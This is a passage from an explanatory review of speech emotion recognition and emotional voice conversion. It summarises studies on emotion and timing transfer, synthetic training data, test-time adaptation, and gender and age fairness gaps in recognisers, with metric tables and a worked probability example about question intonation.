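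Timing is harder to transfer because it depends on the words. *Textless and Non-Parallel Speech-to-Speech Emotion Style Transfer* (Dutta, Jain and Ganapathy, 2025) describes a system that gives one recording the emotion of another without using a transcript. It divides the speech into short units and predicts a new length for each. It then predicts a pitch curve from the units, the original speaker's voice and the other recording's emotion.

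The table compares the output's emotion and timing with those of the recording that supplied the emotion, and its voice with the original speaker's. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. The last column gives Whisper's word error rate on the output.

| Recording that supplied the emotion | Emotion | Timing | Voice | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker, same sentence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 5.6% |
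| Same speaker, different sentence | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 4.9% |
| Different speaker, same sentence | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 5.6% |
| Different speaker, different sentence | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| As above, original speaker not in training | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 13.5% |
| As above, emotion not in training either | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 12.4% |

Timing transferred reasonably well between speakers who said the same sentence, but hardly at all between different sentences. Part of that drop is unavoidable because different words take different amounts of time to say.

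### Expressed emotion

Early emotional voice conversion needed recordings of the same person saying the same sentence in several emotions. Later methods removed this requirement. *Nonparallel Emotional Voice Conversion For Unseen Speaker-Emotion Pairs* (2023) describes a method that uses emotional speech from other speakers to convert the voices of people who have only neutral recordings. A group with no emotional recordings of its own would need a method like this.

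In Dutta and colleagues' results, emotion transfer depended much less on the sentence than timing transfer did. Emotion transferred less well between different speakers, but it still carried over to voices not in the training data. The main drawback was that the voice became less like the original, with similarity falling from about 0.73 to 0.53. The system had been trained on only ten English speakers, and adding 100 hours of audiobooks raised the similarity for new voices to about 0.60.

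Vevo, a rival system trained on 60,000 hours of speech, preserved the voice much better, averaging 0.86, but it averaged only 0.04 for emotion. Preserving a voice well therefore does not ensure that a system can change its emotion.

The experiment also shows how closely emotion and speaker identity are linked. Dutta and colleagues use adversarial training to remove emotion from the numbers that represent the speaker. Without this step, emotion similarity between different speakers saying different sentences fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

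These results are for acted emotions, and the study does not compare age groups or genders. The emotion score also comes from another speech model, which may be less accurate for some voices than others.

### Converted speech as training data

Dutta and colleagues used their system to produce extra training data for an emotion recogniser. They added 100 converted recordings for each of three emotions and tested the recogniser on actors it had not heard. The scores below take account of both missed emotions and false alarms:

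| Labelled recordings per emotion | Without converted speech | With converted speech |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| 200 | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| All available | 65.9% | 67.1% |

The method needed no new labels, because each converted recording kept the emotion label of the recording it imitated. It helped most when labelled speech was scarce. The test used one session with two actors, so it could not have measured a gap between groups.

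*Generative Emotional AI for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023) used synthetic emotional speech instead. One of its collections had only four speakers, all men, and synthetic speech made it possible to add women's voices and new men's voices. Synthetic speech also improved results when the test collection differed from the training collection.

*CO-VADA* did measure the effect on a gap between groups. It used deliberately unbalanced training data, for example with 240 angry recordings by men and 12 by women. It first trained a recogniser briefly, then divided the recordings of each emotion into those that were easy for the recogniser and those that were hard. It assumed that the easy recordings reflected the bias, and converted them to the voices of speakers from the hard ones. The final recogniser was therefore trained on the same emotion in more varied voices.

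This reduced the gender gap in recognition rates from 27.8 to 23.3 points without lowering the overall score or using gender labels in training. Converting randomly chosen recordings reduced the gap almost as much, to 24.0 points, so most of the benefit came from the new voices and not from how the software chose them. The gap barely changed for happy speech. The paper also reports a good balance between accuracy and fairness by age and race, but the researchers had unbalanced the data only by gender. A gap created this way may be easier to reduce than one caused by real differences in how groups express emotion.

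### Adapting emotion recognisers

A recogniser can also adapt to unlabelled speech from new people. Dong, Jia and Dang (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared eleven ways to do this on two collections of acted and improvised speech, IEMOCAP and RAVDESS. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Test | No adaptation | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
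| New speakers, IEMOCAP | 67.1% | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| New speakers, RAVDESS | 72.5% | 73.8% | 69.6% |
| From acted to improvised speech | 51.3% | 51.5% | 46.1% |
| Between collections, RAVDESS | 37.8% | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| Between collections, IEMOCAP | 50.0% | 50.2% | 48.9% |

Only one case improved by more than about a point. The method that worked there recalculates the typical features of each emotion from the new recordings it classifies with the highest confidence. The best method differed between tests, and a developer without labels would not know which to choose.

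Entropy minimisation, which helped speech recognisers adapt to new speakers, generally failed for emotion recognition. Dong and colleagues argue that this is because it pushes the model towards a single confident answer, when a voice can express several emotions at once. They do not report gaps between groups, even though RAVDESS has equal numbers of men and women.

*Personalized Adaptation with Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Continuous Emotion Recognition* (Tran, Yin and Soleymani, 2023) describes a more successful method that also needs no labels from the new speaker. It finds similar speakers in the training data and uses the typical range of their emotion ratings to correct its estimates. It outperformed other personalisation methods on a large collection of podcasts. But similar voices often belong to people of the same gender or age, so the method could apply annotators' assumptions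 about a group to a new member of it.

Fairness may not carry over to new recordings either. *Is It Still Fair?* trained emotion recognisers on American podcasts and tested them on Taiwanese ones in Mandarin. One of its measures is the difference in how often men and women receive a given emotion label, where 0 means equally often. A model adjusted for fairness on the American speech scored 0.11 for anger there but 0.36 on the Taiwanese speech. Using adversarial training to hide gender in both collections lowered the Taiwanese figure to 0.26, but overall recognition was 1.2 to 2.5 points lower, depending on the emotion, than with a model that had no fairness adjustment.

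This method needs gender labels for the new speakers during training. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper reports conflicting results for the earlier model. In one table, that model recognises anger in the Taiwanese podcasts 8.5 points better for women, and in another, 7.6 points better for men. Equal rates are also a doubtful goal if the men and women in the recordings were not equally angry.

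For recognising emotion across age groups, *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026) favours labels based on how people judge a situation, such as whether it is pleasant or under their control.

### Through text or from speech to speech

Some voice assistants turn speech into text, use a language model to write an answer and then read it aloud. The first step loses the speaker's tone. Skerry-Ryan and colleagues give the example "Would you like an apple or an orange?" If the voice falls on "orange", these are the only two choices, but if it rises, there may be others. The transcript is the same in both cases.

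Engineers can add a label such as "sad" to the transcript, but one word leaves out most of the detail, and the label may be wrong more often for some groups. Speech-to-speech systems skip this labelling. Tay and colleagues note that these systems also respond faster and preserve cues beyond the words.

Dutta and colleagues' converter can preserve tone even when noise makes the words harder to recognise. Adding noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech raised Whisper's error rate on the output from 3.7% to 7.7%, but lowered emotion similarity only from 0.67 to 0.64. Expressive timing itself raised the error rate by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, a small drawback for any assistant that relies on a transcript.

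An assistant that receives the speaker's tone may still not act on it, as the simulated emergency calls showed. Audio also exposes the speaker's apparent age and gender to the language model, while a transcript partly hides them. A speech-to-speech system could therefore understand a distressed caller better than a transcript-based one, but stereotype them more. Researchers could test which design is fairer by giving both systems the same calls from different groups and comparing how often each misses distress or makes assumptions about the caller.

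### Social meaning

Normalising pitch makes the woman's rise and the man's rise equal, but it cannot show whether either of them is asking a question. How likely a rise is to signal a question depends partly on how often people in the speaker's group end ordinary statements with one.

As an invented example, suppose that a fifth of all utterances are questions and that 80% of questions end with a rise. If 5% of statements do too, the probability that a rise marks a question is:

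(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 80%

In a group that ends a sixth of its statements with a rise, as Ritchart and Arvaniti's speakers in Southern California did, the probability is:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1/6) ≈ 55%

A model that has learned the first group's habits will mistake too many of the second group's statements for questions. Word order and the rest of the conversation can help distinguish the two, but measuring pitch more precisely cannot.

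The way people express emotion also varies with age. In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, adults were more likely than teenagers to shift their pitch to comfort someone who was sad. A model trained on teenagers' speech might misclassify that shift as the speaker's own excitement or distress.

Voice conversion can make such mistakes worse, because the converted recording keeps its original label. If a tone means enthusiasm in one group and politeness in another, converting the first group's recordings to the second group's voices produces training examples with the wrong label. Lin and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that removing information about a speaker's group can also remove cues to what the speaker means. To avoid both mistakes, developers need people who know how the group speaks to label what its tones mean in context. This would not necessarily require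 new recordings, because they could label existing ones.
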